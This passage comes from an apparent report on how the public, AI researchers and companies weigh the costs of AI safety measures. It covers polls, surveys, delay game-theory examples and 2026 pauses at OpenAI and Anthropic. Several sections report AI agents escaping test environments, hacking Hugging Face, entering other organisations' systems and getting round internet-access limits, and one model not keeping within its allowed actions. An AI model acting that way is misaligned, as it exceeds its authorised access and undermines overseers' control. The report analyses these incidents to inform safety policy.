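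All of this evidence consists of stated preferences, which respondents could express without giving anything up, and some of their opinions are not firmly held. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell only slightly, from 42% to 39%, but many individuals changed their answers in ways that largely cancelled out. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position.

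Sponsors can influence results through the questions they ask and the alternatives they offer. The AI Policy Institute wants more regulation, and asking people to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation suited that aim. But it published the full wording, as well as the question in which support for a ban fell sharply. Its June survey and the Maryland study both used opt-in panels, whose members sign up for surveys and may differ from other people in ways that weighting can't correct.

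Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, found in a survey that Americans wanted stronger oversight but were conflicted about how far regulation should go, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Asked how they felt about AI, 40% were excited, 23% were concerned and 35% were both. People with mixed feelings have something to lose from both strict and weak rules, so their support may be the most likely to drop when safety measures require trade-offs.

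### How to measure willingness to pay

A willingness-to-pay study would replace "even if AI develops more slowly" with a specific price. Researchers would describe a rule and how much it lowers a particular risk, then ask people how they would vote in a referendum on the rule if it cost every household, say, $5 a month. Other respondents would see $1, $20 or $50, and researchers would estimate what the rule is worth to people from how much support falls as the price rises. Economists have used hypothetical referendums like this to value reductions in gun violence.

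The researchers would also have to vary how much protection the measure offers. If people would pay as much to lower the yearly chance of a major attack by a tenth as to halve it, their answers would reflect general approval of safety and couldn't help anyone decide how much to spend. Probability neglect makes this a serious possibility for AI. Delays are worth testing as well as payments. The researchers could ask some respondents about a six-month wait for a new model, and others about a year's delay to a medical treatment.

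A conjoint experiment can measure the same thing if price is one of its features. Suppose that adding independent safety tests to a chatbot subscription raises its appeal by 0.6 points on the scale that researchers estimate from people's choices, and that each extra dollar a month lowers it by 0.15 points. The tests are then worth

$$\frac{0.6}{0.15} = \$4 \text{ a month}$$

or $48 a year. By the break-even rule, with a statistical life valued at $10 million, a subscriber who cared only about her own survival would be right to pay this if the tests lowered her yearly risk of death by at least 4.8 in a million. These numbers are invented, but a real study could put people's answers beside the calculations of economists such as Jones, who worked out what safety is worth without asking people about AI.

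The closest studies of AI estimate the dollar value people place on privacy. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), respondents chose six times between two imaginary subscriptions or neither. The subscriptions differed in monthly price, whether people at the company read the conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. The researchers used the method above to estimate a dollar value for each feature other than price. They left out "neither" choices, so the values describe how people compare subscriptions, not whether they would buy one.

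People readily accept hypothetical prices, so some researchers attach real consequences to their answers. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment with 610 people on a simulated shopping site that offered AI personalisation. Participants stated how much they would pay for a label showing whether future AI systems have data security problems, and they had a financial incentive to answer truthfully.

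Researchers can't simply copy these designs to value protection against a catastrophe. Privacy protects the person who buys it, whereas a filter that stops a stranger from building a weapon also protects people who pay nothing. A customer might refuse to spend $4 a month on such a filter and still vote for a law that makes every customer pay. A referendum question suits AI safety rules better because respondents say what they would pay if everyone else paid too.

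### Agreement across polls

Defenders of the polls can reply that most people favor safety under almost any wording. The AI Policy Institute worded its questions about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Quinnipiac, Gallup and Change Research each used different wording and also found majorities, so a biased question in one survey can't explain all the results.

The sponsors also have different interests. The Special Competitive Studies Project exists to keep the United States ahead in technology, so it had little reason to want a poll it sponsored to find that 80% of Americans would accept slower development. Universities and news organisations ran other polls. The Program for Public Consultation did more than most to present both sides, since half of its arguments opposed testing, including the last one before the vote.

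Support also crosses party lines. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Democrats and Republicans were 5 points apart on mandatory standards and 2 points apart on a formal review before release. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no difference to which kinds of AI regulation people preferred. The parties differed more in Annenberg's poll, where Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say the government had regulated AI too little, perhaps because they took the question to be about a Republican administration's record.

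This reply rebuts the charge that one sponsor or one loaded phrase produced the result. It doesn't answer the objection about price, because none of the polls' questions includes an amount. It is reasonable to conclude that most Americans would accept some delay or expense for AI safety rules, but how much is unknown. Answers about stricter measures can also change easily, as when support for a ban swung from 63% to 21%.

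### Concern and votes

People can want a safety rule, and even be willing to pay for it, without basing their vote on it. In the poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half rated innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competition with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. But respondents rated each aim separately, so they could call all of them important. To learn how much AI matters in an election, a pollster has to ask people to weigh it against issues such as the cost of living and health care.

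The available figures show growing attention to AI but not where it would fall in such a ranking. In June 2026, 74% of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI would become a more important political issue. They were predicting its importance in politics generally, and some may have expected it to matter to other people. Trippenbach and colleagues studied the effect of prominent warnings about AI in 2025 and found little strong evidence that they had increased public interest in regulation.

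Opposition to data centres has grown much faster than demand for regulation. Between the Annenberg surveys of February–March and June–July 2026, the share of adults who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, and the share who strongly opposed them from 31% to 44%. The share who thought the government had regulated AI too little rose only from 65% to 68%, a change within the margin of error. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who opposed a data centre in their community rose from 65% in March to 72% in late September.

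Claims Journal attributes the opposition to rising electricity prices. It also reports that data centres and fear of job losses helped make AI a key issue before the November 2026 midterm elections, and that many candidates in both parties were running against AI expansion. People who vote for these candidates don't necessarily support testing AI models before release. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 38% of respondents would still have refused a local data centre even if its AI systems had to meet safety and security standards.

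Voters who do put AI safety first may not know which party to choose. Labow reports that only 31% of adults approved of how President Trump was handling AI in late September, but the Democrats had gained little from this. On AI, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither.

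## What AI researchers, engineers and managers think of safety measures

Safety measures burden people who work on AI more directly than they burden the public. But "AI developer" can mean a professor, someone who trains models at a company like OpenAI, a programmer who builds an app on another company's model, or the manager who pays for the work. These groups face different burdens and make different decisions.

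| Group | What a safety measure costs them | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | Access to models and data, paperwork | Their own experiments and publications |
| Staff of frontier laboratories, the companies with the most advanced models | Slower projects, a lower value for any shares they hold | How to build and test a model, but seldom when to release it |
| Engineers who build on others' models | Working time, slower or less accurate software | Which model to use, which tests and filters to add |
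| Managers | Money, staff, missed deadlines | Budgets, hiring, release dates |

A survey of professors can't show what managers would accept, because a manager who favours three months of testing before every release may miss her sales target, while a professor who favours it gives up almost nothing.

### What researchers worry about

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London surveyed people who had recently posted AI papers to an online archive. The team analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026), and they think the survey is the largest of its kind. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the results mainly show what academics think. Fewer than one in twelve of the people invited took part, and those interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond.

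People answered one question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories, with up to three per answer.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Lost jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
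| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3.4% as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in public debate, but the figure depends partly on how they categorized the answers. "Alignment and control" covers worries about whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control, and smaller categories cover superintelligence, the disempowerment of humanity and unspecified fears about safety. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12% of answers, which is a minority but more than any single category in the table.

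The question also asked only for people's greatest worry. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction may still name misinformation, because she sees it every day. So the result is compatible with the 2023 survey that Jones cites, in which the median researcher put the risk to humanity at 5% or 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object to that survey because it treated researchers as forecasters and hid their uncertainty. But their own question doesn't produce a probability, so it can't replace that survey in a calculation of expected loss.

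About half of the researchers (51%) thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks, was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. People who expect AGI to arrive anyway may think that a delay would lose years of benefits without preventing the harm.

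### The gap between experts and the public

When choosing from a list of possible harms, AI researchers and the British public both most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. They disagree much more about the benefits. Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public in a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. In the public survey, 36% expected AI to have no positive effect on people's lives, a view fewer than 1% of researchers shared. The comparison is rough, because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later.

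American data show a similar gap. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), presents two 2024 Pew Research Center surveys, one of 5,410 adults and one of 1,013 AI experts. Pew asked whether AI would have a positive effect over the next 20 years.

| Area | Experts expecting a positive effect | Public expecting a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
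| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

Pew asked about AI's effects, not about safety measures, but what people expect from AI affects how much they think a safety measure would make them lose. Someone who expects AI to improve medicine would expect to lose more from a year's delay than someone who expects nothing from it, so two people who agree about the danger can disagree about a pause. Experts also have careers in AI, which gives them a reason to think well of it.

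Many AI scientists see both large benefits and high risks in AI, although the affect heuristic would suggest that people who see such large benefits see few risks. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025), which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 41% perceived both high risks and high benefits, compared with only 21% of the public.

### Researchers' answers when a safeguard has a cost

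In a few survey questions, researchers had to choose between a safeguard and something else they might want. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. This resembles the public's preference for safety over speed. Like the public polls, the survey did not specify how long the delay would be.

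The University College London team asked about a rule that would be expensive for AI companies because they could train models on text and images only with the creator's explicit permission. Among academics, 47% chose this rule, as did 43% of researchers in industry, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The gap may be small because few researchers in industry would personally pay for the licences. In an earlier poll of the British public, 37% chose the rule and a quarter answered "don't know". Leaving out the "don't know" answers raises the public's figure to 49%, about the same as the academics'.

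Researchers cared less than the British public about requiring AI systems to explain their decisions, a safeguard that can make the systems less accurate and could make researchers' own work harder. Most researchers also wanted advanced models to be open source. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define the term, but it usually means that anyone can download and alter a model, which rules out restricted access as a safety measure. An open model may be the only advanced one that an academic without a company's computing budget can study.

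### Staff of frontier laboratories

The best-known survey of laboratory staff dates from April and May 2023, when the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, sent 92 experts 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. Fifty-one replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by outsiders.

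The 25 laboratory staff in the sample supported the practices more than the academics did. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the staff averaged 1.54 across all statements and the academics 1.16. But the staff's support seemed weaker for some measures that would take decisions away from their company or delay its work.

| Practice | Laboratory staff | Other respondents |
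|---|---|---|
| Pause development if tests find dangerous capabilities | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Tell a government body before releasing a powerful model | 0.5 | Academics 1.5, civil society 1.0 |
| Let other laboratories scrutinise the model | 1.2 | Academics 0.3, civil society 0.2 |
| Avoid releasing a model far more capable than any existing one | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With so few respondents, none of these differences is statistically significant, and they are not all in the same direction. Laboratory staff were more willing than others to avoid sudden jumps in capability, which could mean giving up their company's most profitable release.

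The high overall agreement is weak evidence of how respondents weigh costs. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of the statements raised agreement. "Pause the development process", for example, leaves out how long the pause would last and who would decide when to resume. They also chose to survey people with a record of work on AGI safety and governance, so the staff who replied may favour such measures more than colleagues who build products.

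In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts how well 27 measures would reduce four kinds of harm: disrupted infrastructure, damage to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Depending on the harm, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would reduce it. The range was 62% to 87% for outside audits before release, and 51% to 78% for third-party limits that would halt a model's development or release as soon as the model crossed them.

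At least 91% of respondents considered each measure technically feasible, but a company can still find a feasible measure too expensive. Uuk and colleagues assumed that the law would require every measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would supervise it. These assumptions remove most of the reasons a manager might have for refusing. Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry.

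### Asking for the means to slow down

Whether a company can accept the drawbacks of a safety measure can depend on what its competitors do. In July 2026, the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to slow AI development, not for a unilateral stop. A company can stop on its own at any time, but to slow down together with its rivals, it needs an agreement and a way to check that they are keeping it.

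An example with invented numbers shows why someone might support a delay by all companies but reject a delay by one company alone. Three companies could each delay a model by six weeks for more tests. A company that delays alone loses $300 million, mostly to its rivals. If all three delay, each loses only $50 million, because customers can't switch to a rival that didn't delay. Every delay also makes an accident less likely. An accident would hurt the whole industry, so each company gains $40 million from each delay, whichever company makes it.

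| | Gain per company that delays | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company delays | $40 million | $300 million | −$260 million |
| All three delay | $120 million | $50 million | +$70 million |

A manager at any of these companies could sincerely tell a pollster that the industry should delay, and then refuse to delay her own model. Her survey answer is therefore a poor predictor of her behaviour unless the pollster specifies what her competitors will do. Promising to stop if others do is also convenient for anyone who would rather not slow down, because nobody can test the promise until the others have agreed.

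### Engineers who build on other people's models

Most programmers who put AI into a product adapt an existing model, often by training it further on their own data. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 of these programmers for about an hour each and surveyed another 86. They also classified 874 reports of harm or near-harm in the public AI Incident Database.

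The engineers said they took safety seriously, but their practice was less consistent. In the survey, 97% called it very or extremely important to check the data they used for extra training for problems such as bias or private information. Few of those interviewed mentioned studying a model's risks before choosing it, and some relied on the reputation of the company that made it. One tested a chatbot by picking a few questions at random and checking whether the answers were safe, while others combined automatic scoring with human review.

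The survey measured the importance of concerns from 1 to 5 and the use of safety practices from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task"). On a common scale from 0 to 100, the concerns scored between 80 and 89 for importance, and the practices scored between 62 and 75 for use. The conversion is crude because the labels mean different things, but the result fits the interviews. Collecting users' feedback about safety was the lowest-scoring practice, and about one in eight engineers never did it.

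Gao and colleagues also asked what made safety work difficult.

| Obstacle | Engineers who agreed |
|---|---|
| Models are hard to interpret | 87% |
| Gaps in technical knowledge | 86% |
| No good tests or benchmarks | 85% |
| Too few people | 83% |
| Unclear safety policies | 79% |
| Too little money and time | 74% |
| Safety reduces performance | 64% |

Most engineers found safety measures costly, but even more said they lacked knowledge or tools. One cited a rule against "untrusted" software libraries that didn't define "untrusted", so the team had to decide for itself what the word meant. Another worked for a small company without a big budget. A larger budget would help the second engineer more than the first, who needs a clearer rule.

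These obstacles overlap. Hiring a specialist would fix a lack of knowledge but costs money, so cost may matter more than its place in the table suggests. Engineers may also be more willing to blame missing tools than to admit that they skipped a test to meet a deadline.

The incident reports suggest that the engineers underrate some dangers. They rated irresponsible or unintended use, such as letting software choose whom to fire without human review, as least important, but it featured in 31% of the incidents. However, Gao and colleagues didn't study the same products in the survey and the database. The database also contains only harms that someone noticed and reported, so a leak of training data may never appear in it.

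### Managers and the people who write requirements

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024 for *Ethics Practices in AI Development*. They asked about ethics in a broad sense, including privacy, fairness and the prevention of harm. Of the roughly 60 managers who answered questions about their company, 60% said it trained employees in AI ethics and 52% said it regularly audited its systems. The gap is small for a group of that size, so it is weak evidence that companies favor training, which takes a few hours, over audits, which may find faults that delay a product.

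Requirements analysts, who specify what software must do, see the conflict between ethics and deadlines early. Of 34 analysts, 10 said that ethical requirements hindered their projects, and 20 said that the requirements improved them. A company that considers only the drawbacks of these requirements would overlook benefits such as customers' trust or fewer faults to repair later.

Opinions of official rules were also mostly favourable. A quarter of all participants said that government rules and guidelines on AI had a negative effect on their work, and 48% said they didn't. About half of those who saw a negative effect worried mainly about innovation, while others mentioned operating difficulties and expense. These answers don't measure the effect in hours or dollars.

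For *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019), Yong Suk Lee, Benjamin Larsen and colleagues surveyed more than a thousand American managers about their plans for AI. They gave randomly chosen managers information about regulation, such as a proposed law on automated decisions or California's privacy law. These managers rated safety, privacy, bias and transparency as more important than other managers did. They also planned to use AI in less of their business and to spend more on AI strategy, mainly by spending less on training staff to use AI and on AI software.

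Because the managers who read about regulation were chosen at random, the information must have caused the difference in plans. It made managers more concerned about ethics but less willing to adopt AI, even though nobody had yet enforced a rule. However, the managers were only stating intentions, and strategy spending can go to lawyers as well as safety tests. Many of them were also still deciding in 2019 whether to use AI at all, while managers today may be deciding how carefully to use it.

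### Does approval predict adoption?

None of these studies tracked whether people who approved of a measure later adopted it, though some provide indirect evidence.

Schuett and colleagues compared their respondents' opinions with what companies had made public by May 2023. The leading laboratories already assessed risks before release and hired people to attack their models, two of the most popular practices in the survey. Respondents were less enthusiastic about chief risk officers and internal audit teams, which the laboratories seemed to lack. In these cases the laboratories had adopted the more popular practices, but their staff may approve of a practice because their employer already follows it, much as Stockholm's residents came to favour a charge they were already paying. Audits by outsiders were as popular as attacks by hired testers, but OpenAI had only announced plans for such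 audits.

In the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, people who viewed regulation one standard deviation more favourably considered ethics slightly more often in their work, by about 0.23 points on a five-point scale. But when the researchers reversed the analysis, considering ethics often also predicted a favourable view of regulation, so people's work habits may shape their opinions as much as the reverse. People also reported their own behaviour, and those who wanted to appear responsible could have exaggerated both their support for regulation and their attention to ethics.

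Gao and colleagues measured both concern and practice in the same engineers. Their results show that a group can be highly concerned and still have weak practice, but not whether the most concerned engineers did the most testing. The 2019 experiment is the only one of these studies that can show cause and effect, but it measured only what managers planned to do.

A better study would ask managers how many weeks they would delay a product if a safety test raised doubts, and then follow their next few releases. It would have to record the planned and actual release dates and what the tests found. Companies rarely share such records with researchers, but some of their decisions about delays and releases are public.

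## What AI companies do when safety costs time or money

Laboratory staff who answered the 2023 survey generally agreed that a company should pause development if tests find dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, employees signed a letter asking for a way to slow down together. A company may still reject a delay that its staff favour, even if its managers agree with them about the danger.

### Five firms and a shared danger

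Suppose five firms build similar AI models, and an accident at any of them would hurt all five. Each firm can delay its next model to run more tests. A delay costs the firm $40 million and lowers the five firms' combined expected loss from accidents by $100 million. The firms share that benefit equally, so each gains $20 million whenever any of them delays.

A firm that delays alone gains 2 and pays 4, so it loses 2. If all five delay, each gains 2 five times over and pays 4 once:

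$$5 \times 2 - 4 = 6$$

| Other firms that delay | Result if this firm delays | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |

A firm ends up 2 better off by not delaying, whatever the others do. If all five managers reason this way, nobody delays and each firm gets 0 instead of the 6 it would get if they all delayed. Even a single delay benefits the group, since it costs 4 and saves 10, but the firm that delays bears the whole cost and receives only 2 of the saving.

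Promises don't solve the problem, because a firm that breaks its promise while the other four keep theirs gets 8 instead of 6. A law that fined firms more than 2 for refusing to delay would solve it. The problem is also smaller when there are fewer firms. If there were only two, each would gain 5 from its own delay, which is enough that it would choose to delay. An agreement can help its members even if some firms stay out. If three of the five delay, each of the three gets 2, although the two outsiders get 6.

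A report summarised by Fudan University applies similar reasoning to a pause in AI development. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its safety aims. The report therefore proposes that laboratories in several countries stop together, under conditions that others can verify.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that a firm gets only a fifth of the benefit from its own caution. But much of the damage from an accident may fall on the firm that caused it, through lawsuits, repairs and lost sales. Suppose that firm would have borne half of the 10 itself and all five firms would have shared the rest. Delaying then saves it 5 + 1 = 6, which is more than the 4 it loses by delaying, so it delays without any agreement. CBS News reported that Anthropic told investors people could sue it over harm its models cause. But liability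 is a weak deterrent for the largest harms, because a company bankrupted by a catastrophe can't pay for all the damage.

How much a safety delay costs a company can depend on its customers. A bank may prefer a supplier that spends longer on security, while a programmer may switch to whichever company currently has the best model.

A reputation for responsible practices can also help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so, and calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei gives no figures, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), worries that some candidates may name a safety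 practice because they want to fit in. Amodei also concedes that although a leading company has the most influence over others, its lead speeds up the whole field.

The 10 also includes only the firms' losses, so a delay that isn't worth its cost to the industry may still be worthwhile for society.

### How a fault becomes normal

A firm that would gain from caution may also fail to see the danger. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape through a joint. Engineers had known for years that gas sometimes damaged these seals, even though the design was supposed to prevent such damage.

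The American sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the launch in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), using NASA's records, transcripts of investigators' interviews and her own interviews. She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people believed they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. When a shuttle came back with a damaged seal, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety and recorded the risk as acceptable. Similar damage on the next flight then looked normal, and accepting slightly worse damage required only a small extension of the limit. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people in an organisation gradually accept departures from their own standard because nothing terrible has followed.

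On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. They couldn't prove that cold had caused the seal damage on earlier flights, and their managers overruled them after NASA challenged the advice. A presidential commission later compared all the earlier flights and found seal damage on all four with a joint temperature of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The engineers had concentrated on the flights with damage, which hid most of this pattern.

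Vaughan studied this case because it ended in disaster. Organisations that relax a standard without harm rarely attract such attention, so her book can't show how often the process leads to an accident. The same process led to another accident at NASA, where managers got used to insulating foam striking the shuttle during launch until a foam strike led to the loss of Columbia in 2003.

No published study has shown the same process at an AI company, but the conditions for it exist. When models reached outside systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic attributed one set of cases to an error that left the test environment connected to the internet, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Meta attributed its own case to a misconfiguration, KTVU reported. Both explanations may be correct, but it would be dangerous if staff began to regard such escapes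 as routine setup errors and stopped asking why the models had used the opening.

### Near misses as proof of safety

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, at least partly through luck. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge such events in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants read about a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned space mission. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and succeeded only through luck in a third. Participants judged the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the failed one, although he had made the same decisions in every version.

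In another of their experiments, people had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather that might damage it. Those who had learned of earlier near misses were more willing to drive on. They had no reason to think the chance of damage was any lower, but the risk seemed to worry them less.

These missions were imaginary, and the effect depends on how people interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that hurricane near misses made people less likely to protect themselves if the story stressed that no harm had occurred, and more likely if it stressed how close the hurricane had come to causing harm. A company can use this finding by writing incident reports that explain what would have happened with slightly worse luck.

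When an AI agent breaks out of a test and does no serious harm, that is some evidence that breakouts are less dangerous than expected, but the company may still need to raise its estimate of the overall risk. Suppose a company expects an agent, an AI system that acts on its own, to break out once in ten years and to do serious harm in 20% of such cases. It therefore estimates the risk of serious harm at 2% a year. Then three agents break out in a single year and do no serious harm. The company may reasonably lower the 20% to about 12%, but it should also expect more breakouts. If it now expects one a year, its estimate of the risk rises from 2% to 12% a year. Staff who consider only the lack of harm would lower their estimate instead of raising it.

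After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Amodei warned against taking comfort from a near miss instead of treating it as evidence of a fault. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that people could easily dismiss the incident because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He argued that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and that every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. His warning is a forecast about agents that don't exist yet, but he based it on faults that the incident exposed.

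### February 2026: Anthropic withdraws a promise

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more capable models if it couldn't make them adequately safe. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company replaced the promise with published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

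Anthropic said that if only careful developers stopped, less careful ones would set the pace, which is similar to the five-firm example. The company didn't cite an incident. The change had no immediate cost, and it may have spared Anthropic one later.

Anthropic stopped promising to wait, which critics could see as proof that voluntary promises fail once they become expensive. The company still held its Mythos model back for months that same year. But outsiders can rely less on a decision that managers make case by case, because they can't know in advance what the company will do.

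### July to September 2026: pauses after incidents

OpenAI responded to the July attack by pausing some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The two-week pause covered models it was preparing for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August so that it could strengthen its controls first, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it paused more training after another agent got round a limit on internet access.

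Anthropic also stopped some work after finding that its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. NDTV reported that the company suspended certain security evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. In its August statement, Anthropic described the pause as lasting several weeks.

In these cases, the companies acted after an incident and said they wanted to prevent another. They lost training time, but neither put a dollar figure on it.

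On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reported that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and OpenAI said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters reported that the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was allowed to do in internal tests. OpenAI lost the sales a new flagship model would have brought, but could keep selling the previous one. The decision followed the summer's incidents, but the immediate reason was a fault testers found before release.

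OpenAI also shifted 5–10% of its computing power to safety work. AI companies rarely have computing power to spare, so the company gave up other research or services. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing which work counts as safety and how much of it was new. There is also reason to wait for results, because in 2023 OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and Fortune reported a year later that the team had never received it.

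### November 2026: Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his essay, which explains that Anthropic had decided the next generation of models required better security and alignment than the company had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had caused the delay, and that he was prepared to extend it.

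Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers to safety work, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company also fixed more than 18,000 internal weaknesses.

Amodei announced two further restrictions. Anthropic held back new models until it could better detect misuse, and he acknowledged that pausing internal and commercial launches had led to "costly delays" (TVN24, *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI*). The company would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to develop more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

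Anthropic had already told investors about the training delay. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, it said it had put off pretraining by more than a month to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. Part of the benefit went to Anthropic itself, since a company has a strong commercial reason to stop rivals from stealing its most valuable property. In the five-firm example, firms are most likely to adopt this kind of measure on their own.

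| Decision in 2026 | Stated reason | Known cost | Did an incident come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Stopping alone would leave the pace to less careful rivals | None at the time | None cited |
| Summer: OpenAI pauses some training | Stronger controls | At least two weeks of some training | Yes |
| Summer: Anthropic pauses some training and tests | Better security and alignment | Several weeks of some training | Yes |
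| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | An October release | Yes, though tests gave the immediate reason |
| November: Anthropic delays pretraining | A higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks, plus held-back launches | Not as the direct cause, according to Amodei |

The July incident still influenced the November decision indirectly. In September, Amodei had said that the incident and AI's growing role in building new AI systems convinced him the industry must slow down. So every costly pause in the table followed an incident at the company itself or at a rival. This fits the earlier finding that people who learn from experience give rare harms little weight until they see one. But sensible managers would do the same if the incidents taught them something new.

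### How much the November delay changed

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. If the company loses six weeks of a year at that speed, it still makes

$$2 \times \frac{46}{52} \approx 1.8$$

times as much progress as it did the year before. The real loss is smaller, because Anthropic continued its smaller research projects during the delay. The same delay can therefore cost the company a large part of its lead over American rivals and still make little difference to the pace of AI.

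Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group, made a similar criticism in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He and his colleagues welcome Anthropic's steps but argue that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States doesn't have a lead that long, so they want an early pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Their criticism depends on their belief that nobody is close to knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

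Tech Trenches questions whether outsiders can confirm that the delay happened. Only Anthropic knew the original date and will decide when its security is good enough. But the blogger accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also notes that Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so the delay didn't keep that autumn's main products off the market.

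Anthropic's rival Google also released four advanced Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals. If customers moved to those models, Anthropic suffered part of the loss that the five-firm example predicts for a company that delays alone.

### What investors' reactions can show

In November 2026, investors seemed to object to safety measures in one case but not in another. After the Democrats won the midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% in a day and the S&P 500 fell 4.4%. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 9.3%, its competitor AMD 17.3% and the data-centre company CoreWeave 9.8%. NDTV linked the fall to fears that a Democratic Congress would examine data centres more closely and slow their construction. But when Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, its shares rose 15.9% to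 $106.45.

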